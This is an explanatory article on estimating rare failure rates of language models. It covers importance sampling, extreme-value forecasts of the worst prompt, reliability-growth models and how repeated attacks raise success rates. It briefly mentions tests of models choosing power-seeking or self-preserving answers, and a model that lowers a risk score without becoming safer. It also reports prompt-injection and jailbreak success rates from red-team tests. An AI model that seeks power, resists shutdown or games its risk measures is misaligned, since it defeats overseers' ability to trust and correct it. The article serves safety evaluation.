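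If a model fails at a rate of p, a tester needs about 3/p representative tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By the 3/n rule, the same number of tests with no failures would bound the rate at p with 95% confidence. The tester could therefore finish the zero-failure test for that rate by the time the search can be expected to start working. After the first failure, the method reduces the number of further tests needed for a precise estimate.

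The largest search in the study used ten batches of 100,000 tests. If a model failed once in ten million versions, such a search would have a 90% chance of finding no failure and ending with the distribution it started from. A tester can find a failure sooner by starting from those that red-teaming has found, but the tests will then concentrate on failures similar to those.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

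Some failures are rare because even a prompt that can cause them seldom does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied such failures by sending 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models and sampling 10,000 replies to each request. For comparison, they also collected one reply to each request with the model always choosing the most likely next token.

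| Model | Harmful requests answered in the single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In a conventional test with one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would have appeared equally safe, and almost as safe as Phi-4, but the differences are large with 10,000 replies.

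The right-hand column depends heavily on the grader, a small language model, because it checked 10,000 replies to every request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful reply even if none had. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on Olmo-3-7B, at most about one in 50,000, because only 17.9% of requests to that model had a reply flagged. But false alarm rates can differ between models, so some of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B may be grading error.

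Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the replies. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, a technique called *steering*, and used the steered model only to generate samples. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one, calculating each probability by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. A harmful reply with a probability of one in ten million under the original model and one in 1,000 under the steered model would get a weight of one in 10,000.

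The weights become unstable if the two models differ too much, because small differences multiply over a long reply. A 10% difference in probability on each of 100 tokens, all in the same direction, changes the weight by a factor of almost 14,000. Angell and colleagues limited this by mixing the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and by letting the steered model write only the first part of a reply before the original model finished it. Tokens after the switch don't affect the weight because they come from the original model.

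With these adjustments, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, although at that rate 500 direct samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful reply. The main comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful reply, so, as in the arithmetic study, the evidence for accuracy comes from cases where failures were common enough to find by direct sampling.

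Some of the published estimates are far below that range. When another model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the most harmful of 25 versions. Direct sampling confirmed that the highest-scoring versions quickly produced harmful replies, but nobody could check the one-in-eight-million estimate that way. Because wording matters so much, a tester still has to draw many prompts to estimate the failure rate in real use.

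Steering requires access to the model's weights, which most commercial developers don't give to outsiders. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and needs no second one. At intervals, it shifts testing effort towards the partly written replies that seem most likely to end in failure. This estimate comes from the model's internal representations, so the tester still needs access to them.

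### Probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000

Both lines of work follow Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which tests ways to estimate probabilities too small to find by sampling. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and inputs of randomly chosen tokens, so that they could measure the true probabilities. A run counted as a "failure" when the model's most likely next token was a particular target. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input, and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

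Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the target output by changing tokens in ways that made it more likely. Their other methods recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to it, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target, without searching for an input that did. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which turns n records into n² artificial ones.

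Wu and Hilton found that the search methods did better in their tests, but they also pointed out a case where search would fail. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into an apparently random string of digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input will produce it is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. A language model could likewise have failures that occur at a predictable rate but that no search can find. Red-teaming has the same weakness as the search methods, since both depend on finding an example of a failure.

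In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) showed that the ranking of these methods depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton had used a score that becomes infinite when a method estimates a probability of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and applied it to the unadjusted estimates.

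The search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, even though every target sometimes occurred. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. A new method by Parulekar and Liu was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more across targets. The new method did best or tied for best when the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

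Even the reference values were uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety, and warn that nobody has tested whether it works on modern, much larger models.

### A chain of commoner events

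The new method by Parulekar and Liu belongs to a family of methods that break one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one reply in ten exceeds 1,000 words, and one in ten of those exceeds 5,000, one reply in 100 exceeds 5,000 words. The tester can estimate each fraction with a modest number of samples and multiply the fractions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this idea with a system called RareTrap. They studied two ways a model can waste computing power: writing an extremely long reply and repeating itself endlessly. RareTrap needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. For one setting of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers counted a reply of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure and ran the test in four stages.

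1. The system sent 1,000 random prompts and found the length that a tenth of the replies exceeded, which was 878 tokens.
2. It took the 100 prompts behind those long replies and changed them slightly at random, keeping a change only if the reply still exceeded 878 tokens. A tenth of the replies in this new set exceeded 1,719 tokens.
3. It repeated the process from those prompts, and a tenth of the replies exceeded 8,118 tokens.
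4. In the final set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The test took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have produced about one such reply on average, too few for a precise estimate.

This approach can make progress before finding any failures because longer replies indicate which prompts are getting closer to one. It therefore needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the failure. For overdoses, the pharmacy could compare the recommended dose with the safe maximum. Dangerous drug combinations would be harder to test this way if the chatbot's advice went straight from harmless to dangerous.

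The probabilities also depend on how RareTrap generates its prompts. It turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a chosen language model, so the prompts don't resemble what users type. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching vocabularies changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probability of an extremely long reply was 30.5% with the model's own vocabulary and 1.8% with a small Qwen model's.

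Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures are meant for comparing models under the same artificial conditions, not for estimating how often these failures occur in deployment. In four settings where they also sampled directly, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

### Failures that the search misses

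All these methods can underestimate the failure rate if they miss a group of failures. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot also gives dangerous advice in response to one in 50,000 of the messages that aren't about children's doses. The true failure rate is then about three in 100,000, and two thirds of the failures occur where the tester didn't expect them.

The table shows how the results of 100,000 tests depend on how many of them the tester uses for children's doses. The last two columns assume that the tests on children's doses produce the expected number of failures and that no other test fails. All rates are per 100,000 messages.

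| Tests on children's doses | Chance of missing every other failure | Usual 95% interval | Upper bound at 95% for all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (representative) | 14% | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 | 37% | 0.7 to 1.3 | 8.6 |
| 99,000 | 98% | 0.8 to 1.2 | about 370 |

Concentrating the tests makes the usual interval narrower and more likely to be wrong. With 99,000 tests on children's doses, the tester would almost certainly report a failure rate between 0.8 and 1.2 per 100,000, when the true rate is 3. The interval is calculated from the spread of the weighted results, so it doesn't account for failures that never appeared. If a search finds no failures, the same formula gives an estimate of zero with an interval of zero width.

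The last column avoids this error by bounding the failure rate for each kind of message separately and adding the results. With 99,000 of the tests on children's doses, only 1,000 cover the other 99% of messages, and 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of a few in 1,000 among those messages.

Researchers who sample from an altered model face the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it "under-coverage", meaning that the altered model seldom produces some failures that the original model produces. If one of these failures appears in the sample, its enormous weight can dominate the estimate. If none appears, the estimate is too low, even if the altered model produced many failures of other kinds.

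Targeted tests can't by themselves improve the zero-failure bound. If n tests produce no failures, the bound is 3M/n, where M is the largest weight and the same factor used earlier to convert a bound on the test population into one for real use. The weights average 1 over the tests, so M is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the tests are representative. With the 10% mixing that Kim and colleagues used, M could be as high as 10, which would give a bound of 30/n, compared with 3/n for representative tests.

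A lower bound requires outside knowledge about where the model can't fail. When the pharmacy tested only dose questions earlier, it assumed that the chatbot never gives a dose in its other replies. It could justify that assumption with a filter that blocks doses in those replies, but not with a search that found none.

### Proving a lower limit

A search can prove that a failure rate is at least a certain size. Nazeri and colleagues do this for the replies to a single prompt, counting a reply as harmful once it contains harmful text, however it continues. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible replies form a branching tree, and the probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If the reply is already harmful at some point, every continuation from there is a failure, so the failure rate is at least the probability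 of reaching that point.

Suppose the search finds two separate branches that are already harmful, with probabilities of three in ten million and one in ten million. The prompt's failure rate must then be at least four in ten million, because undiscovered harmful branches can only add to the total. This lower limit has no confidence level because it is a sum of known probabilities, not an estimate from a random sample. The program looks first at branches that are fairly probable and whose internal activity resembles that of harmful replies. If this guidance is poor, the limit will be well below the true rate, but still valid.

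In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and limited the search to 1,000 generated tokens. The search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least one in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens, enough for about 70 replies, found no failures and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Better searching can raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound to one in a million by sampling would take millions of replies.

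The proof depends on the definition of harm. In this experiment, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, even if the rest of the text was a warning. The result also covers only one prompt. If that prompt made up one in 1,000 messages to a service, the result would prove a failure rate of only about one in 2.4 billion for the service as a whole.

In principle, the same tree could provide an upper bound. The tester would add up the probabilities of complete replies known to be harmless and subtract the total from 1. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, the tester would have to find harmless replies that account for more than 99.9999% of the probability. If a typical reply had a probability of one in a billion, the tester would need to check about a billion of them, and most long replies are far less probable than that.

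Searching is therefore most useful for rejecting a claim that failures are rare. If the pharmacy required this prompt to fail less than once in ten million times, the proven lower limit of one in 2.4 million would show, after 1,000 tokens, that it fails too often. If the search had found nothing, the lower limit would have been zero, and the pharmacy would still have needed about 30 million clean replies to support its claim.

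## Extrapolating from tests to a larger deployment

When a test reveals a failure, the developer usually repairs it, and the earlier results then describe a version that no longer exists. Since the early 1970s, engineers have tried to keep using those results by extrapolating from the trend across successive repairs. A newer method extrapolates from a few hundred prompts to the much larger number that a model will receive after release. Both methods predict unobserved failure rates, so they depend on a trend continuing beyond the data.

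### Predicting the failure rate after each repair

A *reliability growth model* is a formula that engineers fit to the times between failures while they repair a program. They use it to predict how often the program will fail after the latest repair, without testing the repaired version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one of them, A1, the probability of failure per input at six successive stages of repair was 0.98, 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. The logarithms of these figures lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to about a fourfold drop in the failure rate with each repair. Butler and Finelli extended the line to their aviation target, one chance in a billion of failure in a 10-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, that target is a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

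The line reaches this level after 23 repairs. But developers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 107 trillion inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take about 340,000 years. Finding the last fault in each of the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The growth model saves so little time because it replaces only the last stage of testing. A tester without the model would wait 1.14 million years for one failure from a program that just meets the target. A tester using it still has to wait for a failure from the version before the last repair, which fails up to four times as often, so the saving can't exceed the factor by which that repair lowers the failure rate.

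Less strict targets are feasible. If repairs to a language model followed A1's line, nine repairs would bring the predicted failure rate below one in a million, and finding the ninth fault would take about 270,000 tests. Establishing one in a million as an upper bound at 95% confidence takes three million tests without a failure. The shorter test gives only a prediction from a fitted line.

### Why later repairs help less

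Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 units of test time, a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures in 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units. Test time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold.

These diminishing returns are normal because some faults cause failures far more often than others, and testing tends to reveal the more frequent ones first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find and fixing it helps users less. Adams's study of IBM software, the source of the once-in-5,000-years faults mentioned earlier, gives an extreme example.

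A short calculation shows how slowly the failure rate falls. Suppose a fault causes a failure with probability λ on each test, and developers repair it perfectly the first time it appears. The chance that it survives n tests is about e^(−λn), so on average it adds this much to the failure rate that remains:

λ · e^(−λn) ≤ 1 / (e · n) ≈ 0.37/n.

A fault adds most to the expected failure rate after n tests when its own failure rate, λ, is 1/n. Testing has probably removed faults that cause failures more often than that, and the rest cause fewer failures. If the program began with 1,000 faults, its expected failure rate after a million tests could be as high as 370 in a million, over 100 times the 3/n bound for the same number of tests without a failure. Halving the limit of 370 in a million takes twice as many tests, even if every repair succeeds.

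Some repairs fail, and others introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models ignore new faults or average them out, although there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without a failure, as in the zero-failure test. They still consider growth models accurate in many cases when the reliability target is modest and the tests resemble real use. Engineers can also check how well each growth model predicted earlier failures before they trust its next prediction.

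### Repairing a model by retraining

Developers often repair a language model by training it on examples of better behaviour. This changes numbers that the model also uses for unrelated replies, whereas correcting how an ordinary program handles 29 February leaves most of the program unchanged. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically retrains small models. In one case, the system added 17 training examples to fix a model's last two failures on a benchmark. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, roughly doubling the failure rate, so the system went back to the earlier version.

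Larger updates can also break things that used to work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of open models and counted "negative flips", the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Every update raised average accuracy, but on one set of programming tasks, the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that the old versions had solved.

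Flips were hard to predict. On multiple-choice questions, they were more common where the old model had been unsure, but this pattern was weaker for mathematics and weaker still for code. No other warning sign worked for every task and update, so a tester can't safely recheck only the answers that looked doubtful. Sheng and Lu studied whole new versions rather than small patches. They also took only one answer per question, so some flips may come from slight changes where the model was nearly split between answers.

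*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the same effect in a neural network that researchers retrained on twice as much data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it failed in some cases it had handled before.

Growth models usually assume that reliability approaches 100% as testing and repair continue. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) warns that this may not hold for AI, and mentions a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that adds a constant failure rate to one that falls over time. Retraining could keep the failure rate from falling to zero if each round introduced about as many faults as it fixed.

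A developer can still use a growth curve to see whether repairs are helping, but a bound for the latest version has to come from tests of that version. The old prompts are useful for finding flips, though they are not a fair sample for a new bound if the developer has trained on them.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even a model that stays unchanged will receive far more prompts after release than anyone tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, predicts how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

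An ordinary test records only whether a reply was a failure. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it will be a failure. Prompts with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in ten billion would both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to produce a failure. The method uses these probabilities in five steps.

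1. Draw m prompts from the operational profile and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean more dangerous prompts.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate S, the share of all prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, S is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth highest.
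4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

In the last step, S is 1/n, so log S is −log n. Putting this into the equation for the line gives

−log n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(log n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues mistakenly print this formula with −b instead of +b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form. The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−ψ)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

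Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but elicitation scores are not guaranteed to belong to it.

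### A forecast from 1,000 prompts

Suppose the pharmacy's tester measures 1,000 prompts. The tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the most dangerous has one in 10,000, and the ten scores lie exactly on a line. The scores at the two ends are −2.626 and −2.220, and log S falls from −4.605 to −6.908 between them. The slope a is therefore −5.68, and b is −19.52. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so

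ψ = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) = −1.41, and p = e^(−e^(1.41)) ≈ 1.7%.

With the printed sign, the answer would have been 99.6%.

| Number of prompts, n | Elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 45% |

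If the tester had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about one in 6,000. Finding none would have bounded the failure rate at 0.3%. Averaging the elicitation probabilities along the whole line gives a forecast failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. About 90% of those failures would come from prompts more dangerous than any in the test, so the forecast depends mostly on the part of the line beyond the data.

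The method also needs an efficient way to measure small probabilities. If a prompt's elicitation probability is one in a million, a tester would have to sample about ten million replies to it to see ten failures. That is more than the three million tests without a failure that would bound the whole service's failure rate at one in a million. The forecast saves work only if the tester can calculate elicitation probabilities from the model's token probabilities or estimate them by importance sampling.

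### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. To save computation, they calculated only the probability that the tested model would answer each prompt with one particular sentence. This ignores every other way of giving the same information, so it understates the chance of a harmful reply. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had made them.

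One study used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. It made each forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores, and its average error was a factor of about 250.

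If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were so small that even errors by a large factor made little practical difference, and the average gap between forecast and truth was under two percentage points. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the typical error almost fivefold but hardly helped the log-normal method.

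Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Even a forecast that exactly matched the probability exceeded by one prompt in n would underestimate the worst of n prompts 63% of the time, because there is only a 37% chance that none of them exceeds it. The line underestimated much less often than that, so its forecasts tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this bias to the way the method estimates S for the highest scores. They warn against relying on the bias as a safety margin, because its size varies with the shape of the tail and the length of the extrapolation.

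Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no evaluation prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These failures were common enough to find by sampling, and the larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts.

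A third experiment came closer to ordinary use. A model wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how likely each set was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. On individual questions, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

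### Where the line can go wrong

The forecast assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts after release. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model.

A small sample can miss a whole kind of prompt even when it is drawn from the right distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 messages to the pharmacy's chatbot asks about a drug it handles badly. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a million messages would contain about 100. If the sample contains none, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of message and can't be used to predict scores for this kind. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is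 large enough.

They also tested the method on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. This was a severe test, because it used fewer prompts than Jones and colleagues, who used at least 100, and because each factor is for the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst.

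For a similar measure on one of these models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so a tester can't apply a standard correction.

Chance alone also leaves a wide margin of error, and Jones and colleagues provide no uncertainty estimates. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores is uncertain by a third or more. In the pharmacy example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7%. Changing the slope by about a third in either direction, while keeping the highest measured score fixed, gives a range of 0.4% to 4%. For a billion prompts, the range is 15% to 68%. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the tail is curved or that the test missed a kind of prompt.

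Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest that forecasting for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and new kinds of prompt can appear at every stage.

### Later uses of the method

Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates, which count any reply that a grader considers harmful, not only the single harmful sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a much easier task, since the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The prompts were also rewordings of 309 requests and were split at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests.

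Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it to bring its highest scores closer to the line, using large sets of prompts on which they can check the forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. In their first attempt with toxic prompts, the forecasts improved but the models broke, and most of the replies the researchers inspected consisted of asterisks. Gentler training cut the squared error about threefold, and the models gave normal answers to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so a tester should also check it with measurements not used in training.

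Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release as real prompts arrive, which shortens the extrapolation and can reveal a change in use. A tester can also judge the method by the accuracy of its past forecasts, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for growth models. With 100,000 real prompts, the pharmacy could make forecasts from random samples of 1,000 and compare each with the highest score among the rest. If the forecasts were accurate, a prediction of 1.7% would be a good reason to look for the dangerous prompts before release. Even with a low prediction, the pharmacy would still need clean tests to establish an upper bound.

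## Users who look for failures on purpose

All the bounds so far assume that users choose their inputs for reasons unrelated to whether the model will fail on them. Attackers violate this assumption because they look for inputs that make the model fail. They use each reply to decide what to try next, so their inputs become more likely to cause a failure. An attacker can then cause, at will, a failure that ordinary users would almost never cause.

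### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 9.5% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within another 3,000 attempts. Clean test results therefore can't rule out success by someone who makes as many attempts as the tester did. For short queries to a small model, three million attempts cost about $525 at the prices given earlier.

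An attacker's chance of success often rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a security firm, on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. A single strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been 38% and 99%.

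Differences between targets could explain the gap. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest, the three figures would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as observed. Three figures aren't enough to prove this explanation, and the resistant targets may just need more than 100 attempts. Either way, the success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

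In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how repeated attempts raise the chance of making Claude Opus 4.6 fail. According to VentureBeat, when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. These two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have used as few as 14 scenarios. If it did, the safeguards made a difference in only about three of them.

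In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### A small share of hostile use

Attackers also affect the failure rate of the whole service. If a share a of all use is hostile and succeeds with probability s, and ordinary use fails at a rate of p₀, then

p = (1 − a) · p₀ + a · s,

which is at least a · s, however low p₀ is. The table shows this minimum.

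| Hostile share of use | 0.5% of attempts succeed | 5% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in a million |

A random sample of real traffic includes attacks in proportion to how often they occur, so a bound from it covers the attacks of that period. That proportion can change within a day. If someone publishes a working attack, s rises towards 100%, and a rises too because more people try it. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, an increase in s from 0.5% to 100% raises the minimum failure rate 200-fold, even though the model and its ordinary users have not changed.

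### What a red-team test can bound

Red-teaming can support a statistical claim if the tester counts attackers rather than prompts. Suppose a company independently recruits 100 attackers from some population and gives each 20 hours, and none succeeds. By the 3/n rule, the chance that another attacker from the same population succeeds in 20 hours is at most about 3%, at 95% confidence.

If each attacker had sent 500 prompts, the company could not treat the test as 50,000 independent trials and claim a bound of 3/50,000. One person's prompts reflect the same skills and ideas, so they tend to fail together.

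The 3% bound doesn't apply to attackers who spend 40 hours or have better tools. It also doesn't apply to attackers who share discoveries, because the recruits worked separately. And 3% isn't low for a public service, because at that rate a group of 23 new attackers would have an even chance of including one who succeeds, and a group of 100 would have a 95% chance. Anyone who succeeds can then share the method with everyone else.

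The company also has to consider whether real attackers resemble the volunteers it recruited. Volunteers agree to a contract, work for the advertised prize and usually report what they find. A criminal group or a government may have more money and patience, and no reason to apply. Recruiting more volunteers from the same pool narrows the margin of error but doesn't make the sample more representative of real attackers.

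### Measuring security by effort

Reliability engineers considered these problems in the same year as the two papers on ultra-high reliability. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the effort needed to break a system. Time alone is a poor measure, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort includes money, working hours, skill, and practice on other systems. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, their security function is

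R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. It corresponds to the probability that a program runs for a given time without failure.

The simplest version assumes a constant breach rate of λ per unit of effort, which gives R(e) = exp(−λe). If λ is one breach per 5,000 hours and attackers spend 10,000 hours a year on the system, the chance of a year without a breach is exp(−2), or 14%. That chance reaches 95% only if attackers spend no more than about 260 hours a year. An operator therefore needs to know both how well the system resists a given effort and how much effort attackers will make, and a red-team test measures only the first.

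Littlewood and colleagues doubted that λ would stay constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their success rate should fall over time. But they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The paper suggests that the two effects might roughly cancel, but leaves the question to experiment. It also allows that some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

An attacker's failed attempts can be valuable. Someone who has ruled out half of all possible passwords can sell that information to another attacker, who then needs less effort to break in. In ordinary reliability, the inputs that a program handles correctly don't help later users make it fail. Attackers also abandon methods that stop working and invent new ones, so Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security testing will never have a fixed operational profile.

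Effort is also hard to add up across people, because a thousand people working for an hour each may be more or less dangerous than one person working for a thousand hours. They would be equally dangerous if attackers were independent and equally able, since the chance that a system survives all of them would then depend only on their total effort. Littlewood and colleagues called adding up effort this way "very naïve". A thousand novices may try the same few ideas, while one specialist has time to study the system in depth. But a thousand people with different backgrounds who compare notes could be more dangerous than the specialist.

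The paper proposed testing these ideas with "tame" attackers. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) described a pilot experiment, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. Companies now run much larger tests of this kind on language models.

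### A clean record of 4,700 hours

Anthropic published results in early 2025 from two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that screen users' messages and the main model's replies for dangerous content. It recorded the testers' effort carefully enough to apply these ideas. The testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject.

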